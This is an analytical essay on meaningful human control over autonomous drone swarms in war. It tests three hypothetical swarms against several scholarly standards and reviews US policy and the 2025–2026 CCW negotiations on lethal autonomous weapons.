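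Calling drones subordinates doesn't extend the doctrine of command responsibility to them. Under that doctrine, courts can convict commanders of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Lawyers usually understand it to require that a subordinate committed a crime, which a drone can't do. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the commander's own order or conduct was criminal.

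Supporters can reply that artillery shells and missiles can't question orders, recognise surrender or fear punishment either, and armies still treat them as under command. Devitt quotes Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie, who argue that a device can remain under command even when its user is far away and acted much earlier, provided it has an adequate connection to an identifiable person who directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour. This is a good answer to the claim that a weapon needs a soldier's abilities to be lawful.

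The reply does less to support the case for mission command, because that case depends on machines using initiative as soldiers do. A shell has no initiative, and the gunners decide where to aim it. A swarm that searches a valley for targets has some of a soldier's freedom to choose but, like a shell, cannot understand what it is doing.

The artillery comparison works better when the orders leave the swarm less choice. An order to make up to four attacks within ten minutes on the guns in an empty field is close to an order for a barrage, but an order to "secure the valley" leaves the swarm much more to decide. If the swarm then attacks a convoy that the commander never considered, the Modern War Institute's description of a machine acting before anyone can review it would fit: the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision".

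## Whether human control is a yes-or-no matter

Human control of a swarm involves much more than whether there is a human in the loop, which is often the central question in debates about autonomous weapons. Three hypothetical swarms illustrate this.

- A, the five-second swarm: Forty drones search the roads behind a front line, and their software proposes 40 vehicles as targets. One person looks at a picture of each vehicle for five seconds and approves every strike, finishing in three minutes and twenty seconds.
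- B, the warship swarm: A commander authorises attacks on enemy warships, and on nothing else, for one hour in a stretch of open sea where patrol aircraft have found no civilian ships. Nobody can contact the drones after launch.
- C, the city swarm: A commander authorises attacks on all vehicles in a city for one hour. Nobody can contact these drones either.

Only the five-second swarm has a human in the loop. A rule that requires one would permit that swarm and forbid the other two as if they were equally bad, even though only the city swarm is sure to attack civilians if it works as ordered. The commander at sea probably has a better idea of what the drones will hit than the person who approves a vehicle every five seconds.

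### People who are present but do not judge

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop describing weapons in terms of a "loop". He points out that the phrase "in the loop" sets no standard for what the person does, so it applies equally to someone asleep at the controls and someone studying the target. The operator of the five-second swarm is awake, but sees a picture that software has already labelled, and people in a hurry tend to accept what a machine proposes. At 30 seconds per vehicle, the same 40 decisions would take 20 minutes.

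People also disagree about what counts as being in the loop. DiNapoli uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping the distance. James Baker, whose book DiNapoli cites, holds that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to use the machine. On that view, even the city swarm has a human in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop, which would leave the warship swarm without a human in the loop.

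A person can exercise control even when deciding quickly. An article in Just Security counts it as meaningful human control when a fighter pilot has only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. But the pilot usually knows before the fight which aircraft are likely to be in the area and has only one of them to think about, while the operator of the five-second swarm faces a new vehicle, a new road and new bystanders every five seconds.

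*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) offers a better test than whether a person is present. First, operators must make informed, conscious decisions. Second, they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Third, the force must have designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, to ensure effective control. The operator of the five-second swarm fails at least the second requirement, because someone glancing at one picture can't tell who is about to walk past the vehicle. The warship commander might meet all three without approving any individual ship.

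Focusing on the person nearest the machine can also misplace blame. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. But accident investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli cites a report that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in the crew's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

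### Decisions made before the attack

In some ordinary air strikes, the person who releases the weapon makes almost none of the important decisions. Merel Ekelhof, who interviewed or talked with more than 50 practitioners about targeting, describes one such strike in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018). An F-16 pilot has to attack a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain, using bombs that steer themselves to a GPS position.

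Before the pilot takes off, intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander vet and approve the target compound. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, recommended weapons, the points to aim at and a weather forecast. The pilot then flies within range and releases the bombs at the moment the computer suggests. The pilot will probably not see the target, and does not gather intelligence about it or assess whether the attack is legal.

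Ekelhof concludes that control over such an attack is spread across many people and several phases, and that one should ask how the whole military organisation controls its targeting decisions. This mission passes the loop test because a pilot pressed a switch, although the people who made the judgement had finished their work hours earlier. An essay from the Modern War Institute describes a hypothetical autonomous strike that kills six non-combatants, after which the public asks only whether the operator had control. The designers and the planner who authorised the weapon for that area also made decisions that mattered.

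On this account, the five-second approvals could be acceptable if staff had spent a week vetting 40 bunkers and the operator only had to confirm that nothing had changed. But the software found these 40 vehicles a moment ago, so the operator has no earlier judgement to rely on.

The warship swarm is a harder case. Staff have studied the sea, the enemy fleet and the software, but nobody has chosen the individual ships, whereas somebody chose the compound that the F-16 bombed. Amoroso and Tamburrini think control at the planning stage can work for targets already known, but helps little with targets that appear during the mission. Where civilians are present, control only at the planning stage also leaves a state with a duty to protect people but no way for its agents to influence what happens to them.

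Amoroso and Tamburrini consider some missiles to be under full human control even though, when fired together at a particular line of tanks, they divide the tanks among themselves. Their reason is that a person chose that line. The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches a box on the map for targets. They think the missile chooses the targets in this mode, even though the operator must believe that the box contains valid ones, and they call Brimstone a borderline case. The warship swarm is similar, but its search lasts much longer.

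The length of the search matters because conditions can change between a decision and its effect. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares a weapon's user to an archer. An expert archer senses the wind and shoots during a lull, but the wind can still change while the arrow is in the air. Control over the result therefore depends on how long the weapon searches and how much can change in that time. Relatively little changes in an hour on an empty sea, but a ship at 20 knots covers 37 kilometres, so the patrol aircraft would have to search that far beyond the edge of the area. In a city, thousands of drivers may set off within the hour.

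### Several scales at once

People who call one weapon "more autonomous" than another may mean quite different things. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, separate three:

- the relationship between person and machine, meaning whether the machine waits for a person, works under supervision or works alone
- the complexity of the machine, from a simple mechanical switch to software that learns
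- the task that the machine performs

A machine's complexity, how much it does without a person, and the harm its mistakes can cause can vary independently. For example, a toaster and a landmine are both simple machines that work alone once someone has switched them on, but a mistake by the mine can kill someone.

The city swarm may need the simplest software of the three, since it only has to tell vehicles from everything else. The warship swarm has to distinguish a frigate from a freighter, and the five-second swarm may use very advanced software and still wait for a person. So neither the complexity of the software nor the person's place in the loop shows how dangerous a swarm is. The three scales help people describe a weapon accurately, but they don't determine how much human control is enough.

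Amoroso and Tamburrini think a person has to do three things: stop the weapon when it malfunctions, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. How much control this takes depends on the mission, where it happens and how the weapon works. They would write "if-then" rules that each link a type of weapon and use to one of Sharkey's five levels of control. By default, a person would choose the targets, and states would have to agree on every exception.

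The warship swarm would probably break these rules. They would let software select targets in some places, including an empty sea, but if people are aboard the target, a person must still approve each attack, because sailors may have surrendered or be too badly wounded to fight. They reject weapons that choose targets alone unless the limits on space and time are so tight that every choice can "entirely and reliably" be traced to a person. An hour at sea is probably too long to meet that condition. They would require a person to choose the targets for a swarm hunting vehicles in a city.

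### Whether different facts would lead to a different result

Suppose a swarm's software correctly identifies 50 warships in a row. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, would want to know what the software would have done if one of the 50 had been something else. They describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, seemingly perfectly. It relied on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

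They turn this into their first condition for meaningful human control, called tracking, which they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For a swarm, it comes to roughly this:

1. If civilians were near a target, the system would detect them.
2. If there were no civilians, it would not report any.
3. If what it detected gave the responsible people a moral reason to hold fire, it would hold fire.

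The "system" here includes the people who operate it, so a human check can supply what the software lacks. No system will get this right every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people have to set a reasonable threshold.

The warship swarm would satisfy much of this if tests had shown that it does not attack ferries and fishing boats. It would probably fail if a warship surrendered, because its software may not recognise surrender. In the five-second swarm, only the operator is likely to react to an ambulance, and may miss it. The city swarm fails completely, since it would attack a bus whether it carried soldiers or schoolchildren.

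The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used the system. That person need not have been in full control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Pilots similarly have a duty to check beforehand that an aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. An operator who agrees in advance to approve a strike every five seconds may be responsible for that choice. If the operator was not free to refuse, responsibility falls on the officer who set the pace.

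Tracing is easy for the city swarm because the drones attacked all vehicles, as the commander had ordered. The wrong lay in the order. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals. The city swarm fails only the tracking condition, and only because that condition refers to the relevant moral reasons, which people have to agree on first. An artillery commander who shelled every car in a city would also be in control, and would be committing a crime. A test of control therefore can't replace the legal duties to distinguish civilians and weigh the harm to them.

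### How the tests rank the three swarms

DiNapoli proposes a simpler standard, under which control of a system is generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can do this by designing and testing the system, operating it, and supervising it. The less they do of one, the more they need of the others. A father can let his own child walk ahead if the child has learned to stop at the kerb, but he may need to hold the hand of a neighbour's child.

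This suits the warship swarm if engineers have tested it thoroughly. It suits the city swarm less well, though DiNapoli does address orders that are too broad. If a commander sends a drone after a man in a blue hat in an area full of men in blue hats, and it kills the wrong man, DiNapoli holds the commander mainly responsible.

DiNapoli also thinks a person can control a swarm without controlling each drone, by watching the results and correcting the group. In a footnote, DiNapoli compares this to microwaving popcorn, where nobody controls the individual kernels but anyone can stop the oven when they smell burning. This kind of supervision limits how often a swarm repeats a mistake, but it doesn't protect the people harmed before the supervisor notices the mistake.

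*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), written for a Dutch project on drone swarms for soldiers and rescue workers, concludes that meaningful control of a swarm is necessarily spread over several layers. In Longo's view, people don't have to direct every drone, but they and their institutions should control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and the classifications that matter morally. According to research Longo cites, effective oversight requires real power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The operator of the five-second swarm has the power to refuse but lacks the relevant information.

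None of these writers considered the three swarms, so the verdicts below are inferences from their tests.

| Test | A: five-second swarm | B: warship swarm | C: city swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person approve each strike? | Yes | No | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre: informed decision, enough information, tested weapon | Fails on information | Can pass | Fails |
| Ekelhof: control across the whole process | Weak, because nobody vetted the vehicles earlier | Strong on place and category, absent on individual ships | People made the decision, but a bad one |
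| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking | Weak | Good, except for surrender | Fails |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracing | Unclear who is responsible | Passes | Passes |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini: level fitted to the case | Too low, unless people chose the targets earlier | Too low, a person must approve each ship | Far too low |
| DiNapoli: understanding and shaping the outcome | Fails if approval is a reflex | Passes if testing was thorough | Order too broad, commander responsible |
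| Longo: control of purpose, boundaries and classifications | Human control of the classification is only nominal | Mostly present | Nobody separates civilian from military vehicles |

Most of the tests rank the warship swarm first and the city swarm last, whereas the yes-or-no rule ranks the five-second swarm first and doesn't distinguish between the other two. Amoroso and Tamburrini's test is the main exception, since it would forbid the warship swarm as it stands. The rankings also depend on details. If one of the 40 pictures took two minutes and the others were of tanks in an open field, the five-second swarm might rank higher. If fishing boats often crossed the sea area, the warship swarm would rank lower.

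### The case for a firm rule

These are good reasons to think that control comes in degrees, but the law need not treat it that way. Speed also comes in degrees, and the law still sets a speed limit because drivers left to judge for themselves would often judge in their own favour. A firm rule for weapons would forbid all three swarms, because it would allow force against a target only if a person with the time and information to judge that target had decided on the attack.

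Inspectors could enforce such a rule more easily. To judge how much control the commander had over the warship swarm, they would have to find out what the commander knew about the shipping, how thoroughly engineers had tested the software and how likely a ferry was to appear. Under a firm rule, they could start by matching attacks to approvals, and twelve attacks with eleven approvals would prove a breach. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann for states to record each engagement and give the record to a treaty organisation when there is enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous attacks.

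This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the five-second swarm would have 40 approvals for its 40 attacks. Longo warns of procedures that "merely demonstrate control on paper". Inspectors would also need to know what the operator saw and for how long, so they would still have to judge the quality of control. But they could prove the worst violations without judging quality.

Treating control as a matter of degree also makes limits easy to loosen gradually. If each new operation extends the time limit by a tenth, a one-hour limit grows to more than two hours after eight operations, and no single extension looks like a change of policy. An "empty" sea can become a "nearly empty" one, and "warships" can come to include supply ships. Each change has a recent precedent that was only slightly stricter. Under a firm rule, people can see that the first such change is a violation.

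Statements by American officials suggest how such a shift can happen. In 2021 an Army colonel working on defences against small drones said the forces had no authority to take humans out of the loop. By 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer no longer thought it possible to keep a person involved in every decision an autonomous system makes. DiNapoli, who collected these remarks, notes that the department's policy never mentions the loop. The example therefore shows how easily an unwritten limit can change, but it gives little evidence about whether a written limit would last.

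The argument about responsibility starts from Ekelhof's own finding that many people share control. If the warship swarm sinks a ferry, each of them can blame someone else. Longo lists the likely excuses: the designers only built an early framework, the testers confirmed the system met its requirements, the managers relied on expert advice, and the operators say the system acted by itself. Naming a responsible person for every attack would end this. But the USS John S. McCain case shows how naming someone can replace an inquiry. The rule is fair only if the named person was really able to judge the attack and refuse it, and if investigators still look at everyone else.

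The last argument would apply even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. Devitt retells Paul Scharre's story from his service with a sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre and the others did not target her, although a weapon programmed to kill might legally have done so. They judged that killing this particular girl would be wrong, which a machine following a lawful target profile would not have done. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that people facing an autonomous weapon lose in advance any chance to appeal to the humanity they share with someone on the other side.

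Ordinary war already falls short of this standard. The F-16 pilot knows nothing about the individual soldiers in the compound, and the staff who approved the bombing probably know little more. If every killing required a decision about the person killed, most artillery and bombing would be wrong too. Some people accept that conclusion, while others can defend the narrower claim that people may attack a group they have considered but may not send a machine to pick out human beings. This claim fits the girl's case well, but it applies less clearly to the warship swarm, whose targets are ships that each carry perhaps 200 people.

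A firm rule can also have conditions. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons forbids "in all circumstances" attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on military targets within a concentration of civilians, so the ban depends on where the target is. The "if-then" rules are also conditional, and they combine firm lines with different levels of control. DiNapoli prefers a flexible standard, like the "reasonable person" in negligence law, whose meaning becomes clearer as people apply it. That works for road accidents partly because courts decide thousands of cases, but courts rarely hear cases about swarm attacks, and the armed forces hold most of the evidence.

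A firm rule forbids some attacks that a careful commander could have made safely, possibly including those of the warship swarm. Supporters should admit this, but they can still argue that it is worth giving up some attacks at sea to stop commanders who would call a city district "empty".

### Whether armed forces should use such swarms anyway

All of this is relevant to premise 4, that armed forces should use swarms even when it is impractical for people to approve each target. Its supporters cite military advantage, what rivals are doing and the need to defend against other swarms.

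The relevant military advantage is the extra gain from dropping approval, which is smaller than the whole value of the swarm. In the earlier example of 100 drones that lose their link after a person has approved 40 attacks, the gain is at most the other 60 attacks, minus any that hit the wrong thing. In the five-second example, one person finishes in three minutes and 20 seconds, while four people taking 30 seconds per vehicle would finish in five minutes. Saving 100 seconds and using three fewer people is a poor reason to accept strikes that nobody has properly judged.

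Speed can protect civilians. Devitt asks whether it would be moral for a missile to abort by itself if a child walked into the targeted building after launch, and thinks preventing the harm seems just. This is a good reason to let machines call off attacks without asking anyone. It gives much less support to letting them start attacks, because wrongly starting an attack can do more harm than wrongly calling one off, which only misses a target.

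Britain once gave up some of this advantage deliberately. An earlier version of Brimstone worked only autonomously, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, this shows that even the users of such weapons doubt whether autonomous attacks are permissible. Restraint was easy in Afghanistan, though, because the Taliban had no air force and little ability to jam Western aircraft. The same choice would be a greater disadvantage against Russia or China.

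Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that security competition between rivals pushes only towards more automation. If one side takes 30 seconds to approve a strike and the other takes none, the slower side may lose weapons it could have used. DiNapoli replies that the same reasoning would justify dropping any restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons and the duty to treat wounded enemies humanely, all of which put the side that obeys them at some disadvantage.

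The reply is right about the law, since an enemy's violations don't cancel one's duties to civilians, but the danger of losing remains. Copying a rival is often a poor way to reduce that danger. An autonomous swarm that hunts vehicles in the enemy's rear doesn't stop the enemy's drones from arriving. If both sides cut their approval time from 30 seconds to five, neither gains an advantage in speed, and both judge their targets less well. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a benefit in requiring human control because it ties the pace of attacks to the speed at which people can think. That benefit depends on both sides accepting the limit.

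The rivals' large swarms have appeared only in tests and announcements, so they also seem less advanced than they would have to be for the argument to hold. Their progress so far supports research, testing and better defences now, but it doesn't yet show that anyone must send a large swarm to attack without human approval.

Premise 4 is most convincing for defence. Suppose 60 attack drones fly at a base at 100 km/h and the defenders detect them three kilometres away. The drones will arrive in 108 seconds. In that time, one person who takes ten seconds per drone can judge ten of them. Six people could judge all 60, but would have only eight seconds left to shoot them down. Armed forces long ago accepted automation against this kind of attack. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries in 2015 with defences that could fire by themselves under human supervision.

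The case for automatic defence doesn't apply to a swarm searching for trucks in a town, where a mistake can easily kill civilians. It also doesn't fully apply to defence against crewed aircraft, as the Patriot missile system's mistakes showed.

If nobody can control a weapon well enough, commanders can limit it until somebody can, or not use it. The five-second swarm can fly once it has more people or more time. The warship swarm is the best candidate for an exception to per-target approval, provided that the commander limits the number of attacks on each ship so that drones don't keep striking one whose crew is abandoning it. A shorter time window would also help. Extra staff or testing would not make the city swarm acceptable, because the order itself is unlawful.

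The hardest case for this reply is a mobile missile launcher about to fire on a city while the enemy is jamming every link. If the launcher is in open country, a commander may be able to authorise attacks on launchers there for a few minutes, with good reason to expect no one else nearby. If it is parked among houses, nobody can know when the drone is launched who will be beside the launcher when it arrives. People in the city may die if the commander holds fire, but an attack may kill people in the houses. A commander who sends the swarm has to be able to justify the risk to the people in the houses using only what was known before the swarm was launched.

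## What national policies and treaty drafts require

American policy and the main drafts from the United Nations talks in Geneva do not require a person to approve each target. They call for human judgement in general terms and list limits that people can set before launch, such as an area or a duration. Under these rules a careful commander could probably send the warship swarm, but nobody could lawfully send the city swarm.

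### The American directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or when a person must exercise that judgment. Approving each target would satisfy this wording, and approving any attacks within an area for fifteen minutes might too.

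The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects individual targets or specific target groups, and as autonomous if the weapon selects its own targets. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks. The classification therefore determines who in the Pentagon must approve a weapon, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the targets.

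A swarm can fall on either side of that line, depending on what counts as a "specific target group". If an officer picks out six tanks at a crossroads and twelve drones divide them up, the officer has selected the group. If the officer orders attacks on any tank in a valley, the drones determine which objects belong to the group, and the swarm seems autonomous. A tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive falls between these two cases. Just Security questioned in July 2026 whether the directive's categories fit such different kinds of group.

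The 2023 revision left this line in place. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch agreed that little had changed and called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. One addition that matters for swarms requires designers to ensure that a weapon completes its attacks within an area, as well as a time, consistent with what its commander and operator intended. Otherwise the weapon must stop or seek an operator's input.

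President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026 in a memorandum known as NSPM-11. It gave the department 90 days and requires yearly reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

CSIS wants the new version of the directive to count targeting software itself as an autonomous weapon. If a computer on the ground chooses 50 targets and sends one set of coordinates to each of 50 drones, each drone only flies to its coordinates, like an ordinary guided missile. An official who reviewed only the drones would miss the software that chose the targets. CSIS argues that its definition follows from the directive's existing test, which is based on the human's role rather than what the weapon is made of.

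### Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine

Britain's Ministry of Defence announced in 2022 that it opposes weapons without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life cycle. A British diplomat told the Geneva talks in September 2026 that human mechanisms of control are "only one facet" of the controls that the law may require, according to a transcript produced by speech-recognition software (United Nations, 2026). In the British view, it is critical that people make the legal judgements, which other measures can then put into effect. Software that keeps a drone inside a boundary would be one such measure, provided that a person judged where to draw the boundary.

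The charity Action on Armed Violence has criticised Britain's plans for autonomous targeting. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties, and faults the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, a force can't learn whether its limits on area, time and targets work.

In a 2022 paper for the talks, China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, work without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, a working abort button would be enough to exempt it from the ban. In September 2026 China still had concerns about particular paragraphs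 of the draft, but its diplomat did not say which ones in the session transcribed in United Nations (2026).

Russia argues that existing law fully covers these weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions. Its diplomat told a United Nations meeting in September that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" themselves. It is hard to see how a state could breach that rule. Russia could say, for example, that programming its V2U drone, which reportedly picks its own targets, is its chosen form of control.

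Ukraine seems to have no published equivalent of the American directive. CSIS describes the usual practice on both sides of the war as one pilot per drone, with a commander deciding whether to attack. This is close to per-target approval, but a unit that abandoned the practice would not be breaking any published rule.

### The draft of December 2025

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 member states. Between 2024 and 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) drafted "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result will be a treaty. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is provisional, and nothing in it was final until states had agreed on everything.

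The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should ensure this through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limits on the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements
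- safeguards that stop the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to military objects

None of these measures requires a person to approve each target. The limit on engagements applies to attacks that the weapon carries out "autonomously", which implies that nobody approves each one. The draft also doesn't require that a person be able to veto an attack. It joins deactivation and self-destruction with "and/or", so a swarm that nobody can contact could comply if a timer disabled each drone after fifteen minutes.

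The definition covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The word "identify" was contentious because a government could argue that a commander who loads a target profile for tanks has already identified the targets, and that the weapon therefore falls outside the rules. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, reports that the chair asked delegations in May 2025 whether people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects a target. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes delegations arguing by September over "identify" and pre-set target profiles. The December draft includes the word but adds that a weapon stays within the definition even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". The chair added this to keep the definition from narrowing, according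 to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

The definition also covers "one or more weapons" that work as an integrated whole, which seems to fit a swarm. If so, a limit of four engagements would apply to the whole swarm, not to each drone. But the draft might not cover the five-second swarm at all, because a person intervenes before every strike, even if carelessly.

### What states removed by September 2026

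The chair circulated a full draft report on 7 July 2026 and a revised one on 3 September, according to documents listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objects. The ICRC wanted that restriction restored but still considered the draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations.

Belgium warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many deletions followed in the final week.

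| Provision in an earlier draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Restriction to military objects | Gone by July |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Missing from the text under debate in the final week, when Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for its return |
| Ban on making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Gone by 3 September |
| Explainability | Gone by 3 September |
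| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Absent from the final report |
| Ethical considerations | Absent from the final report |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Absent from the final report |
| Limits on a system changing its own mission parameters | Absent from the final report |

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. Some of the losses matter especially for swarms, because a software update can change which drone may add targets, and a swarm's behaviour is harder to predict than a single drone's. The United States said the negotiating group had needed more time to agree on the question of modified weapons, but did not dismiss it.

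States also replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel had argued that the old phrase could be read as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Singapore objected for similar reasons to a proposal that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. That proposal would have come close to requiring an abort button that always works, and few swarms could have met that requirement while being jammed.

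Hours before the group adopted the report, the chair clarified how it understood the definition, according to a United Nations transcript. On this reading, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. The five-second swarm would therefore count if its software could also attack without waiting for approval. The chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that personnel have identified, from a category within which the system picks the targets. A swarm that is given a category is still covered by the definition. American policy draws a similar line between groups that an operator selects and targets that the weapon selects, but the chair's reading settles the case of "any tank in the valley" more clearly.

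The group adopted the report by consensus early on 5 September, having stopped the clock so that the meeting officially ended on the 4th. The report still contains prohibitions and requires control and human judgement, which people may exercise directly or indirectly. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

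The report went to the CCW's Review Conference in November, where any member state could block a decision. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 member states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. After the September session, Human Rights Watch put the number at 70, more than half of the membership.

A bloc of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. Early in the week, a proposal to negotiate one by 2028 had majority support, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the supporters then made concessions. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions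 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that it gave no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

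Løvold objects that the outcome gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules, but they would have had that veto under a mandate to "negotiate" too, because the CCW decides by consensus. The majority did lose a commitment to aim for a treaty with prohibitions. States that want binding rules without Russian or American consent would have to negotiate them elsewhere, and the resulting treaty would not bind states that stayed out.

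### Restating the law or adding to it

Türkiye accepted the September report on the understanding that its references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". It also opposes using the group's work as a basis for a binding instrument. Russia sees no need for new restrictions. The United States wants further work to clarify how existing law applies, and has resisted broader international rules. It voted against a UN resolution on military AI in 2025 after supporting a similar one in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

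The ICRC partly agrees. It told the talks that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. In its view, existing law does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Unlike Türkiye and Russia, the ICRC does not think that law is enough. It proposes banning the targeting of people and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, both of which would add to existing law.

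Whether a text restates existing law also depends on the state it applies to. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it stated for the record that accepting the report does not mean accepting every provision as customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined. A treaty that repeated the Protocol's duty to review new weapons would add little for France, which is a party, but could create a new treaty obligation for Türkiye.

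Even a text that only restates existing duties could make them easier to check, if its measures were compulsory. The ICRC considers all the listed measures a minimum, but Canada does not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" risk turning safeguards into options. The ICRC itself reads "can" as requiring users to be able to impose a limit, but not necessarily to impose one. The measures also set no maximum area or duration. A commander who authorised attacks across 1,000 square kilometres for a week would therefore have set limits, and the dispute would again be about whether the commander could anticipate the effects.
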